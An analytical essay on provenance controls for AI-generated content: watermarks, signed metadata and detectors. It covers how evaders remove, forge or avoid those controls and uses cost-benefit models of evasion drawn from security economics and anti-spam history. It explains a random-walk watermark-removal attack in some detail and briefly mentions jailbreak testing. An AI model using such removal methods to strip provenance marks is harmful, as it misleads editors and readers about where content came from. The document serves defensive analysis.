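# Provenance Controls That Make Evasion Costly Rather Than Impossible

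## Provenance controls and why none is unbreakable

A provenance control is any measure that lets other people learn where a piece of content came from or how it was made. Paper makers have long used physical watermarks for this purpose. Digital versions drew wide attention in 2023, once AI-generated text and images had become good enough to pass for human writing and photographs. That summer the White House got large AI companies to promise to develop ways of telling users when content is machine-made (Srinivasan, 2024, *Detecting AI fingerprints*). Supporters hoped such measures would limit scams and disinformation and help courts judge whether evidence is authentic. But every provenance control can fail against someone willing to spend enough money or effort, or to accept enough risk or loss of quality.

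Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded high street and wants a local newspaper to print it as a photograph. This person is an evader, someone who tries to misrepresent where content came from. The newspaper's picture editor could look for four kinds of evidence.

The company behind the generator may have put a watermark in the picture, a pattern hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can find. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, SynthID, in which an encoder slightly changes the finished picture and a decoder later looks for the change, without needing the original picture or the prompt. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The designers have to trade the mark's invisibility against the amount of information it carries and against its robustness, meaning how well it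 survives ordinary editing and deliberate attack. A visible mark would be easy to make robust. Other schemes add the watermark while the model is still generating. Srinivasan compares this to loading dice. The model chooses among possible outputs by rolling virtual dice, and the developer loads them according to a secret scheme, which leaves a pattern that chance would rarely produce.

Google opened its stand-alone detector to everyone on October 7, 2026, after long limiting it to selected testers (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and support for Apple's is planned (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). If the editor uploads the flood picture and the detector finds a mark, one of those companies' tools almost certainly made or edited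 it. If the detector finds nothing, the editor knows only that it could not read a mark from those companies. A camera may have taken the picture, a generator outside the scheme may have made it, or someone may have removed the mark.

Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it and exposes later tampering. The main standard comes from an industry coalition, C2PA, and anyone with software that reads the standard can check a record. A valid record can give the editor more information than a watermark can, such as which tool made the file and what edits followed. But the record is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes, and the company therefore puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID mark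 on its images. Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, point out that a document stripped of its signature therefore looks the same as one that was never signed.

Cameras can sign photographs with the same technique. The digital-rights group EFF considers this more workable than marking machine-made images, because publishers want to keep a signature that helps show a picture is real. But most cameras will never produce such a signature, so the editor cannot treat a missing one as proof that the flood picture is fake.

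A provider can also store its outputs, or a compact numerical fingerprint of each, for later comparison, without altering the pictures. Only the provider, or someone it authorizes, can search that store, and the provider must keep a record of everything its customers make. A match ties a picture to that provider's model. A picture from that model may not match if an evader has altered it enough, and the lack of a match doesn't show whether another company's model made the picture.

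The remaining control is the after-the-fact detector, a program that looks for traces generators leave unintentionally. Google offers businesses one that examines pixel artifacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies, and that covers other popular models besides Google's own, according to InfoQ (2026). The main advantage of such a detector is that it needs no cooperation from whoever built the generator. But a positive result is a statistical guess that usually leaves the exact source unknown, and Gowal and colleagues regard these detectors as generally less reliable than watermarks. Part of the reason is the false-positive rate, the share of content without the mark (or, here, without a machine origin) that a detector wrongly flags. The designer of a watermark picks a secret key at random, and so can calculate how often unmarked content would match it by chance. An after-the-fact detector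 has no key, so its error rate depends on what genuine photographs look like. Srinivasan thinks even 1% is too high for many uses. At that rate, a picture agency that received 10,000 genuine photographs would flag about 100 of them as fakes.

### Removal, forgery and avoidance

If the generator did mark the flood picture, the evader could try to remove the mark by altering the picture until the detector no longer responds. Cropping and compression sometimes do this by accident, so designers test their marks against such everyday changes. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand, as EFF stresses, because the evader can change the file's data directly and isn't limited to ordinary edits.

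Forgery means giving content a false mark of origin. This evader would have no use for a forged AI watermark, but a forged camera signature would be very useful. A politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph, however, could have an AI mark added to it and call it a fake, and Gleichauf and Geer expect states to work hard at counterfeiting their enemies' marks. Srinivasan guesses that evasion is the more typical attack, but forgery leaves the editor with false evidence rather than none, and once forged marks circulate, people have less reason to believe genuine ones.

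In avoidance, the evader makes the picture with an unmarked substitute, a model or tool that applies no watermark, so the robustness of the watermark is irrelevant. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, can be such a substitute because its developer no longer controls what it produces. Gleichauf and Geer add that nobody can make unwilling developers join a marking scheme, and EFF expects states to build their own generators. The evader must accept any loss of picture quality and any extra trouble that come from using the best unmarked tool instead of the marked one.

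### The impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves, under two assumptions, that better engineering cannot produce a strong watermark, meaning one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without significantly degrading the content. The proof does not cover weak watermarks, which withstand only a specified set of changes, such as edits up to a certain size.

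It starts from an observation about what the attacker wants. A student with a watermarked essay does not need a paraphrase of it, since any other essay that would earn the same grade will do. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure quality with a function *Q*(*x*, *y*), which grades a response *y* to a prompt *x* between 0 and 1. The attacker succeeds by finding another response *y*′ that the detector does not flag and for which *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*). The assumptions are these:

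- **Quality oracle.** The attacker can compute *Q*, and so can tell whether a candidate is as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues defend this on the ground that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing it.
- **Perturbation oracle.** The attacker can make small random changes, of which at least a fraction ε<sub>pert</sub> preserve quality. A long enough chain of such changes must also be able to lead from any good response to any other.

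With both, the attacker can take a random walk through the good responses, keeping each small change that preserves quality and discarding the rest. After enough steps, the result hardly depends on the starting response, and it doesn't depend on the secret key because the attacker never used it. A detector with a low false-positive rate, ε<sub>pos</sub>, can flag only a small fraction of all good responses, so the final response escapes detection with a probability close to 1 − ε<sub>pos</sub>. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees about half that probability, because it imposes its conditions only on responses of at least median quality. With a false-positive rate of one in ten, the guarantee is 9/20. A fuller version gets arbitrarily close to 1 − ε<sub>pos</sub>.

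Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack. On news passages written by Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model, it brought three text watermarks below the usual detection threshold. For one of them, the average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above the level expected of unmarked text. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the altered passages slightly worse than the originals, at −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The small model that proposed the changes could not have written passages this good by itself. When it wrote whole passages, the judge strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. For images, 100 accepted changes defeated two watermarks on average, again with a slight loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the model making the changes was not much weaker than the models under attack.

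The assumptions fail when a prompt has exactly one correct answer, because the attacker has no other acceptable answer to move to, though the developer then has no room to hide a watermark either. They may also fail for program code, where a quality oracle would have to check whether an altered program still does exactly what the prompt asked. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that no universal oracle of that kind can exist and that approximations take too much computing for the attack to be realistic. This seems right for an attacker who wants one method for all code, but a programmer with a single program and a good set of tests already has something close to an oracle.

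The flood picture is an in-between case. Zhang and colleagues require the final image to be as good a response to the prompt as the original, but not to show the same scene. An evader who needs one particular street, with the right shop signs, has a stricter standard. Fewer images meet it, and the walk among them may be slower or get stuck.

The theorem also doesn't establish how much work removal takes. It bounds the number of attempted changes in proportion to *t*<sub>max</sub>/ε<sub>pert</sub>, where *t*<sub>max</sub> is the number of accepted steps the walk needs before its starting point stops mattering. If half of all attempts preserve quality, 100 accepted steps take about 200 attempts. If one in fifty does, they take about 5,000, and each attempt requires an edit and a judgement of quality. For most kinds of content, nobody knows *t*<sub>max</sub>. The bound can also overstate the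 work needed, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed to work on every scheme may be far less efficient than the best attack on a given one.

They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve. In their thought experiment, a model is so capable that a user can add conditions to a prompt until only one good answer remains. A model that gives this answer cannot vary it to hide a mark. The models of 2023 could not follow such prompts.

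Defenders can still prove guarantees against narrower threats. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who query the detector in batches, and shows that the detector's answers reveal a fixed part of the watermark's secret only up to a random rotation. A guarantee like this doesn't contradict the impossibility result because it covers only attackers whose actions are restricted.

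### The work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) advises designers to compare the cost of getting round a security mechanism, known as its work factor, with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing a guess every ten seconds would need up to 53 days without a break to find it, while a computer trying a million passwords a second would need less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate depends on which attacker the owner faces.

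Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the idea of a work factor carried over well from physical locks to computers. Many computer protections have no systematic attack whose steps one could count. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or find a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Watermarks arguably suit the idea better because, where the impossibility result's assumptions hold, a systematic attack exists, and one can count its steps and estimate the resources they require. An easier attack may also exist, so any measured work factor is provisional.

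An evader will also look for the cheapest route. If removing a watermark costs $1,000 but an unmarked generator can produce an equally convincing flood of content for $5, evading the control costs only $5.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a companion idea, compromise recording, in which a mechanism reliably reveals a breach rather than preventing it. Their example is a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can break into the cabinet, but the damage will show. Watermark removal can similarly leave a forensic trace, a statistical sign that a removal tool has processed the content. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) examined 750 images produced by five removal attacks. Only one image had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped a detector trained to spot the attack's traces. Ateniese had co-written the impossibility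 proof, and he and Goonatilake argue that it does not make watermarking pointless. They also show that a remover could in principle leave no trace. Saltzer and Schroeder had given a similar warning, that a clever attacker can undo logical damage, unlike the physical damage to a cabinet.

### Whether a removable mark is worth having

Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID, call perfect security impossible and say they concentrated on making key attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible". On policy, Srinivasan argues that watermarks should make evasion hard enough that most machine-made content stays identifiable, and that nobody should rely on them where the stakes are high. Even Zhang and colleagues grant that weak watermarks can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, although they will not stop a determined attacker.

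EFF concludes the opposite, that watermarking is unlikely to work, because most schemes so far have proved easy to remove. EFF also argues that a public detector lets a remover edit and test until the result comes back clean, while a secret one forces every check through the company that made the mark, which may mean handing over private messages. Google has now opened its SynthID detector to the public, but users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons regrets this requirement because it shuts out people without such an account. It has some merit as a defence against evaders, since an operator who can tell users apart can limit how many tests each one runs. Gowal and colleagues list limits on detector queries among the available protections. Without them, a few hundred tests by one evader would hardly stand out. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app already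 handle over a million requests a day, according to Kitson (2026), in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*.

Gleichauf and Geer argue from computer security that defeating a defence often takes fewer resources than building it. That may be true, but a lock still protects a bicycle if picking it is more trouble than the bicycle is worth to the thief, even if making the lock took more. Their argument that a defence should never fail silently is stronger. Unless removing a watermark leaves a trace that somebody looks for, an editor gets the same blank result for a cleaned fake as for a genuine photograph. If editors start to treat a blank result as a sign of authenticity, removing the watermark makes the fake more credible, and its victims are worse off than if there had been no watermark. OpenAI has tried to discourage this reading by having its public checker, which covers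 images and audio made with its own tools, give no definite verdict when it finds no signal.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which evaders each writer has in mind. EFF is thinking of states, among others, and a state can certainly get around a watermark. Srinivasan is thinking of the mass of content from popular tools, whose users mostly lack the skill to remove a watermark. EFF itself allows that watermarks may help people understand reshared content when nobody means to deceive. The dispute is over people like the one with the flood picture, who would happily fool the newspaper if it took no effort but might not bother if it took an evening's work and left the picture looking worse. How many of them a given amount of effort or loss of quality would deter depends on what they stand to gain and lose, which no test of a watermark can measure.

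## How an evader weighs costs against gains

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. Schechter and Smith (2016), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, use this reasoning to estimate when thieves will find computer systems worth breaking into. With a few changes, the same reasoning applies to people deciding whether to evade a provenance control.

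In an invented case, someone has a language model write 10,000 short travel articles for a website that shares its advertising income with contributors. An article that passes as human writing earns 50 cents, while one that the contributor declares to be machine-written gets a label and earns 30 cents, because fewer people read it. The developer watermarks the model's text, and the website checks for the watermark and pays nothing for an article whose origin the contributor tried to hide. The contributor can accept the label or try to remove the watermark.

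### The decision, term by term

Let *n* be the number of items, here 10,000, and *v* the value of each one if it passes, here $0.50. This value is net of the expense of turning an item into income or influence, so it can be well below the item's price. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that thieves who steal bank passwords often fail to get any cash, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, notes that propagandists may spend more on maintaining fake accounts than on writing posts.

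Removing the mark may make the article worse. The quality loss, *q*, is the share of the item's value that removal destroys. If clumsy rewording drives away a tenth of the readers, *q* is 0.1 and an article that passes earns 45 cents. The size of *q* depends on the control. A doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), holds that attacks on hidden watermarks always damage the content, while an evader can erase metadata or a visible mark without damaging it. The damage may be slight, though, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' random-walk attack.

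The next term, *d*, is the chance that the website catches the article anyway. Part of the watermark may survive, the removal tool may leave a forensic trace, or a reader may complain. Goonatilake and Ateniese warn that harmless processing can look like removal, so they want investigators to treat a detector's score as a reason to look closer, never as proof. A website that raises *d* just by making its detector stricter will therefore also accuse honest contributors. If *d* is 0.2, four articles in five pass and the average falls to 36 cents.

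An evader who gets caught may lose more than the income from the item, for example through a fine, a closed account or expulsion from a university. If this additional loss is *L*, the average additional loss per item is *dL*. The travel website only withholds payment, so *L* is zero.

The remaining costs come from the removal itself. The per-item cost, *c*, covers computing and any checking by hand, say one cent. The evader pays the fixed cost, *F*, only once, say $50 for a removal tool. Spread over 10,000 articles, that adds half a cent each. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) illustrates why this matters with a system that costs $1,000 to break. It may be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, but only if the thief can't use the same break for ten or more thefts.

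Finally, *a* is the value per item of the best alternative, which for this contributor is the 30 cents from a labelled article. Evasion pays when

(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)*v* − *c* − *dL* − *F*/*n* > *a*.

With these numbers, the left side is 0.8 × 0.9 × $0.50 − $0.01 − $0 − $0.005 = $0.345. Evasion pays, though the batch brings in only $450 more than with honest labelling. If the website improves its detection and raises *d* to 0.4, evasion yields $0.255 and the contributor earns more by accepting the label.

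The contributor's running costs matter much less. At the original detection rate, cutting *c* to zero adds only one cent to the contributor's gain per article. Evasion stops paying once *d* passes 0.3. A defender could get the same result by raising *c* from 1 cent to 5.5 cents, *F* from $50 to $500, or *q* from 10% to just over 21%. The website could also charge contributors 23 cents for each article it catches. That small charge is enough because the contributor gains so little from evasion.

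The formula leaves out the fact that the evader acts on a guess about *d*. A student who has heard that the university's detector never misses may not try to remove even a weak watermark, while one who has heard that it is useless may try to remove a strong one. The formula also doesn't show that the fixed cost, *F*, stops mattering once the evader has paid it. Someone who already owns a removal tool compares only the remaining terms, so a control that relied on a high *F* no longer deters them.

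### A student, a content farm and a propaganda office

The same tool can be worth buying for one evader but not for another. In the hypothetical cases below, all three evaders can buy the $50 tool, which costs one cent per item to run and reduces each item's value by a tenth.

| Evader | *v* | *n* | *d* | *L* | *a* | Evasion yields, per item | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $200 | 1 | 0.05 | $1,000 | $100 | $70.99 | No |
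| Content farm | $0.05 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | $0 | $0.03 | $0.026 | No |
| Propaganda office | $1 | 10,000,000 | 0.2 | $0 | $0.56 | $0.71 | Yes |

The student must recover the tool's full $50 cost from one essay. The risk of punishment costs another $50 on average, although the university catches only one cheat in twenty. Writing the essay unaided is worth $100, after allowing for the time it takes and a probably lower mark. Deterring this student takes both costs. If a friend lends the tool, or the university never punishes anyone, evasion yields about $121, more than the $100 from writing unaided, so the student cheats.

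The content farm's decision depends on the one cent per article it costs to run the tool, because each article is worth only five cents, or three with a label. The tool's purchase price is negligible. The farm would pay $5,000 for a tool that cost nothing to run, since evasion would then yield 3.1 cents per article, slightly more than accepting the label.

The propaganda office can spread almost any fixed cost over its ten million posts, and a foreign court is unlikely to punish its staff. That volume is realistic. Musser estimates from Twitter's releases that accounts linked to Serbia posted about 17 million tweets in total, and accounts linked to Saudi Arabia about the same number, in campaigns that Twitter had exposed by the end of 2021. The office's alternative in the table is to pay people to write. From press reports on wages and quotas in Russian operations, Musser puts the average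 cost of a human-written post at $0.44, within a range from $0.06 to $1.91. If a post is worth a dollar, the office keeps 56 cents after paying the writer. Evasion gains it 15 cents more per post, so the office could spend up to $1.5 million developing a removal tool before human writers became the better choice.

Any dollar value assigned to a propaganda post is a guess, and the office producing the posts may have no better estimate. Musser doubts that propagandists look for the cheapest method. Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after it became possible, and faked images spread only once easy-to-use tools appeared. Some departments may prefer to employ many writers, if their standing depends on the size of their staff. A tedious extra step could therefore deter such evaders more than its dollar cost suggests, and even a large saving might not change their methods.

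### What counts as success

A provenance control succeeds when it gets an evader to stop, disclose where the content came from, produce less of it or accept worse output. If the evader instead buys a tool to get around the control and keeps producing just as many articles of the same quality, the control hasn't succeeded, because readers are no better off even though the evader has spent money.

Whether giving up on removal is a success depends on what the evader does instead. In the travel example, the contributor turned to labelled articles at 30 cents each, so readers learned how the articles were made. If the 30 cents had come from an unmarked substitute that writes slightly duller articles, the arithmetic would be the same, and at a *d* of 0.4 the contributor would again leave the watermark alone. But the website would receive 10,000 unmarked articles. The switch costs the contributor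 something, and duller articles may do less harm, yet readers still can't tell where the articles came from. A provider that counted only attempts to remove its watermark would wrongly record this as a success.

Evaders take the cheapest route, so the price of their alternatives also limits how much a control can cost them. Musser modelled companies that monitor their language models and shut out propagandists. In a campaign of ten million posts, ideal monitoring could cost a propagandist up to about $3.5 million if the alternative was human writers, but under $250,000 if it was an open model 90% as reliable. Musser left watermarks out of the cost model because they make an output less valuable without making it more expensive to produce. The formula above can include them, since *d* and *q* both reduce an item's value.

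In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) focus on disclosure. In their model, creators on a platform can work without AI, use it openly or conceal their use of it. Viewers discount labelled work, and they discount it further if the platform exposes a creator who hid the use of AI. For illustration, Wu and colleagues assume that the platform detects AI 60% of the time and that exposure removes another fifth of the labelled value. Without a penalty, a creator who uses AI then gains by disclosing it only if the label leaves at least 77% of the work's value intact. A penalty worth a quarter of the work's unlabelled value lowers that threshold to 48%. A moderate *L* can therefore lead many creators to disclose, but a harsh public reaction to labels makes disclosure less attractive.

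The platform may not want to set such a penalty, because it takes a share of the creators' income and loses money when a label puts viewers off. Wu and colleagues find that as AI-made work becomes more valuable, the most profitable penalty falls from a level that deters all concealment to zero. Once such work is valuable enough, better detection also lowers the platform's profit. These results depend on the assumption that the platform cares only about its commission, and a platform that worried about regulators or departing advertisers would enforce more. Still, the platform has the most control over *d* and *L* and may have reasons to keep both low.

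The formula is least helpful for working out how a control might make an evader produce less, because it treats all items as alike when some articles are worth more than others. Suppose a labelled article always earns 60% of what an unlabelled one does. If the detection rate, quality loss and running cost are the same as in the travel example, and the contributor has already paid for the tool, removal is worthwhile only for articles worth more than about 8.3 cents. The contributor will label the rest, and a higher running cost raises this threshold.

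Risk can also limit the size of a batch. Schechter and Smith analyse a thief who automates an attack on many targets and loses all the loot if any one of them leads to discovery. A contributor whose whole account is at stake is in much the same position. Leaving other costs and alternatives aside, if each article adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of losing everything, the most profitable batch is about 5,000 articles. Beyond that, the added risk lowers expected income by more than an extra article raises it.

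### Attacks that scale and attacks on chosen targets

A criminal who wants money attacks only if the average gain, counting failed attempts, exceeds the cost. Most people who neglect security escape harm because attacking them would not be profitable. Security engineers have often assumed instead that an attacker keeps trying until something works, so a defender must block every possible attack. Herley argues that this can't describe the situation of the ordinary internet user. Even if there were two million criminals, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most users would never meet a persistent attacker.

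Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as in mass phishing. Any step that takes effort for each target, however small, breaks this condition. An evader can therefore scale up despite a high *F*, but not despite a high *c*. A watermark that software can strip unattended is a weak obstacle to a content farm. But if a person has to spend even one minute checking each cleaned article, the check costs nine cents at $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range of wages, which is more than a five-cent article is worth.

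Targeting individuals can still be profitable if the targets are valuable enough. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim must find victims of well above average value, and that these are rare. By its figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The attacker also has to recognize them. Suppose a fraudster prepares a separate faked photograph for each victim, removes the watermark by hand, and needs one victim in twenty to pay. If only one person in 10,000 would ever pay, the fraudster must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among those people as among everyone else. Few traits are that informative, so most of the people who would have paid never receive a photograph.

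Herley restricts the argument to crime for money. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake picture has already chosen the target and doesn't need to make a profit. The effort required may deter such a person too, but we can't estimate how much by counting victims and average returns.

Evaders who do work at scale also face the risk that their removal method will stop working. Schechter and Smith calculate the value of a method of breaking into computers by dividing the expected profit from one theft by the chance that a theft will expose the method and lead defenders to repair the weakness. Doubling that chance halves the method's value, even if the police catch no more thieves. A removal tool can similarly lose its value if defenders study its outputs and learn to recognize them.

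If each travel article has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the tool, the tool will last for 1,000 articles on average instead of 10,000. Its $50 price will then come to five cents per article, and evasion will yield 30 cents per article, the same as labelled articles earn. The website can achieve this without catching a larger share of articles, but it needs someone to look for new methods, and other websites need to hear what that person finds. Schechter and Smith argue that organizations known for sharing such information make less attractive targets.

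### How much to spend on defence

Defenders have budgets too. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should pay to protect a set of information. In their model, the expected loss is the damage from a breach multiplied by its probability. Spending lowers the probability, but each additional dollar lowers it by less, and no finite amount brings it to zero. The firm should stop when one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

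Suppose a news agency expects to lose $1 million a year to undetected fakes. Spending $250,000 on checks would halve the loss, $500,000 would reduce it to a third and $750,000 to a quarter. The agency should spend $250,000, because that saves $500,000, while the next $250,000 would save only about $167,000. Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of relationships between spending and loss, including this one, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. They also find that spending little or nothing on the most vulnerable information can be right, because protecting it costs too much. Likewise, a provider might decide not to watermark the kinds of text from which anyone can easily remove the mark.

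The 37% figure isn't a general law. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a curve that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justifies spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one condition on the curve's smoothness brings the share arbitrarily close to 100%. Nobody has shown which curve describes any real defence, so the percentage is of little use for setting a watermarking budget, though the rule about the last dollar still holds.

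A more serious limitation for provenance controls is that Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed. They assume an attempted attack is equally likely whatever the firm does, whereas making evasion costly is meant to reduce the number of people who try. Willemson notes that the model leaves out how defence raises the attacker's costs, and that it is unclear how much a given amount of defensive spending raises them. A million dollars of engineering might add a dollar to the cost of removing the provenance mark from each image, or a hundredth of a cent. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) recommends that governments weigh the expense of development, computing, infrastructure and winning users' trust against the benefits of watermarking. To do this, they need some estimate of how much that spending would raise evaders' costs.

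### Measuring the cost of evasion

Schechter defines a system's cost to break as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". A test can give only an upper bound on this cost, because it measures one method used by particular people with particular tools. A better attack can lower that bound, and only a change to the control or to the prices of labour and computing can raise it again.

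Expert hours are a natural measure of difficulty when attacks take skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses them for jailbreaks, techniques that get an AI model to give answers its developer tried to block. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold. The Institute's team still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Another team with a better idea might need less time, and the next user of a known jailbreak needs hardly any. An ordinary user working alone might need far longer or never succeed. Expert hours are therefore an upper bound on the time the quickest attack takes, but not on the time the average evader needs.

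Researchers measure automated attacks by the computing work they take. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), which tests text watermarks, limits each attacker to a set number of model calls, candidate edits or optimization steps, depending on the type of attack. Some of its attackers ignore how the watermark works, while others tune their changes against the known algorithm. Tests that use only untuned attacks probably overstate the work needed for evasion. These counts are easy to convert to money. At an assumed tenth of a cent per attempt, 200 attempts cost 20 cents, which is negligible for the student with the $200 essay but four times what the content farm's article is worth.

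The count means little unless the result is still usable, since anyone can defeat a watermark by deleting the text. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* therefore also scores how much of the content survives, from 0% to 100%. In other studies, people compare the altered item with the original. Such ratings help estimate *q*, but the raters may not value what the evader values. A rater might not mind a small change to a shop sign that could ruin the flood picture for someone who needs to fool a local newspaper. An evader can also run an attack several times and keep the best result, so an average rating may overstate the loss.

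Market prices include things that laboratory tests miss, such as the seller's labour and risk. Herley cites a market in which criminals bought access to infected computers in rich countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand. If someone openly sells watermark removal at two cents an image, removal costs no more than that for any customer who can find the seller and trusts the result. But a low price can reflect weak demand as well as easy supply. Stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts because, according to Herley, thieves struggle to find people willing to pass the money on.

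Bounties can give both an upper and a lower bound on the cost to break a system. If a company offers $5,000 for a working attack and somebody delivers one, the cost to break was at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the attack for the same sum. While the offer stands unclaimed, Schechter treats the reward as a lower bound, provided the company has fixed every weakness already reported. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys of its encryption system, and Schechter suggests that the unclaimed money may have encouraged other firms to adopt the system. To avoid overpaying, a company can start with a small reward and raise it until somebody claims it.

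An unclaimed bounty on a watermark would be weaker evidence. Schechter's reasoning holds only if capable people know of the offer and can't get a better price elsewhere. A propaganda office that had built its own removal tool and expected to save a million dollars with it would have no reason to hand it over for $5,000.

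## What anti-spam measures show about charging for each attempt

Spammers face the same decision as a content farm, except that each message is worth far less. Defenders have tried for decades to raise the cost of sending each message. Researchers have measured what one large spam campaign earned, so the arithmetic can use real figures.

### Paying for e-mail with computing time

Sending one more e-mail costs almost nothing, so spam can be profitable even if hardly anyone responds. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed charging senders in computation instead of money. Before each message went through, the sender's computer would have to compute a function that was "moderately hard, but not intractable". Someone writing to a friend would barely notice a few seconds of computing, but a spammer writing to ten million strangers would need ten million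 times as much.

The function must be slow to compute but quick to check. One of Dwork and Naor's candidates was finding a square root modulo a prime number. In a toy version, the sender must find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. One answer is 6, and the receiver can check it with one multiplication, since 36 = 23 + 13. With a prime hundreds of digits long, finding the root takes many multiplications, while checking it still takes one.

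Adam Back invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, independently in 1997. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender's software works as follows:

1. It writes a line containing the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It hashes the line and checks whether the result starts with the required number of zeros.
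3. If it doesn't, the software changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
4. Once a line passes, the software attaches it to the message.

The receiver hashes the line once and checks that the address is right, the time is recent and the same line hasn't arrived before. If the hash must start with 20 binary zeros, the sender needs about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) attempts on average. Each additional zero doubles the sender's work without adding to the receiver's. Because the line contains the recipient's address, a spammer needs a new solution for each recipient.

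### Stolen computers and busy senders

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable for someone who buys computers to send it. They put the cost of running each computer at no more than $1 a day and allowed the spammer another $1 a day in wages. Spammers were then charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and sellers of high-margin goods could afford to pay that again. At the higher price, a computer covers the $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day, so each puzzle must take 43 seconds to keep it from sending more.

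The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 would leave a margin of about a factor of 33. That margin would shrink because spammers would buy faster machines than honest people use. Laurie and Clayton estimated that it would fall to a factor of 8, even with puzzles designed to narrow the gap in speed.

They thought spammers were more likely to steal the computing power. Viruses had already put many home computers under the control of strangers, and owners would have little reason to suspect that their machines were solving puzzles in the background. If spammers controlled a million of these machines, the roughly 47 billion messages they sent worldwide each day in June 2004 would come to about 47,000 per machine. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require a puzzle that took 346 seconds, which would limit each machine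 to 250 messages a day. That limit is only about four times what the average legitimate sender's machine sent.

Many honest senders send far more mail than average. Laurie and Clayton checked a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider and found that 1.56% sent more than four times the average. Hourly limits were worse for honest senders, because many people switch on a computer just before sending their mail and can't spread the puzzle-solving over the day. Depending on the puzzle, between 5% and 13% of users would have had trouble sending their mail.

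Some of these busy customers were probably running mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton would excuse from solving a puzzle for every subscriber. Without that exemption, a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers would need 40 days of one computer's time for each issue. Other busy senders, such as online businesses that write to many customers, would still have to solve the puzzles.

The figure of a million stolen machines was an informed guess, and the 1% target was strict. Under the same assumptions, a puzzle taking less than four seconds would have halved the volume of spam while affecting almost no honest senders. But the best commercial filters already held spam to about 6% of legitimate mail, and halving what remained was a small benefit for changing everyone's mail software.

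One response was to require only suspicious senders to solve a puzzle. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed using existing spam filters to identify them. This spares most honest people, and it could give wrongly suspected senders a way to get their messages through. But spammers could still solve the puzzles on other people's computers, and Laurie and Clayton expected hybrid schemes to be complex and fragile.

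### What one spam message earned

Laurie and Clayton had to estimate spammers' income from press reports and advertised prices. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured it by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers under common control (a botnet). They ran eight machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the computers sending the spam, and used these machines to replace the links in the messages, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised shop. The copy took no card details, and the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

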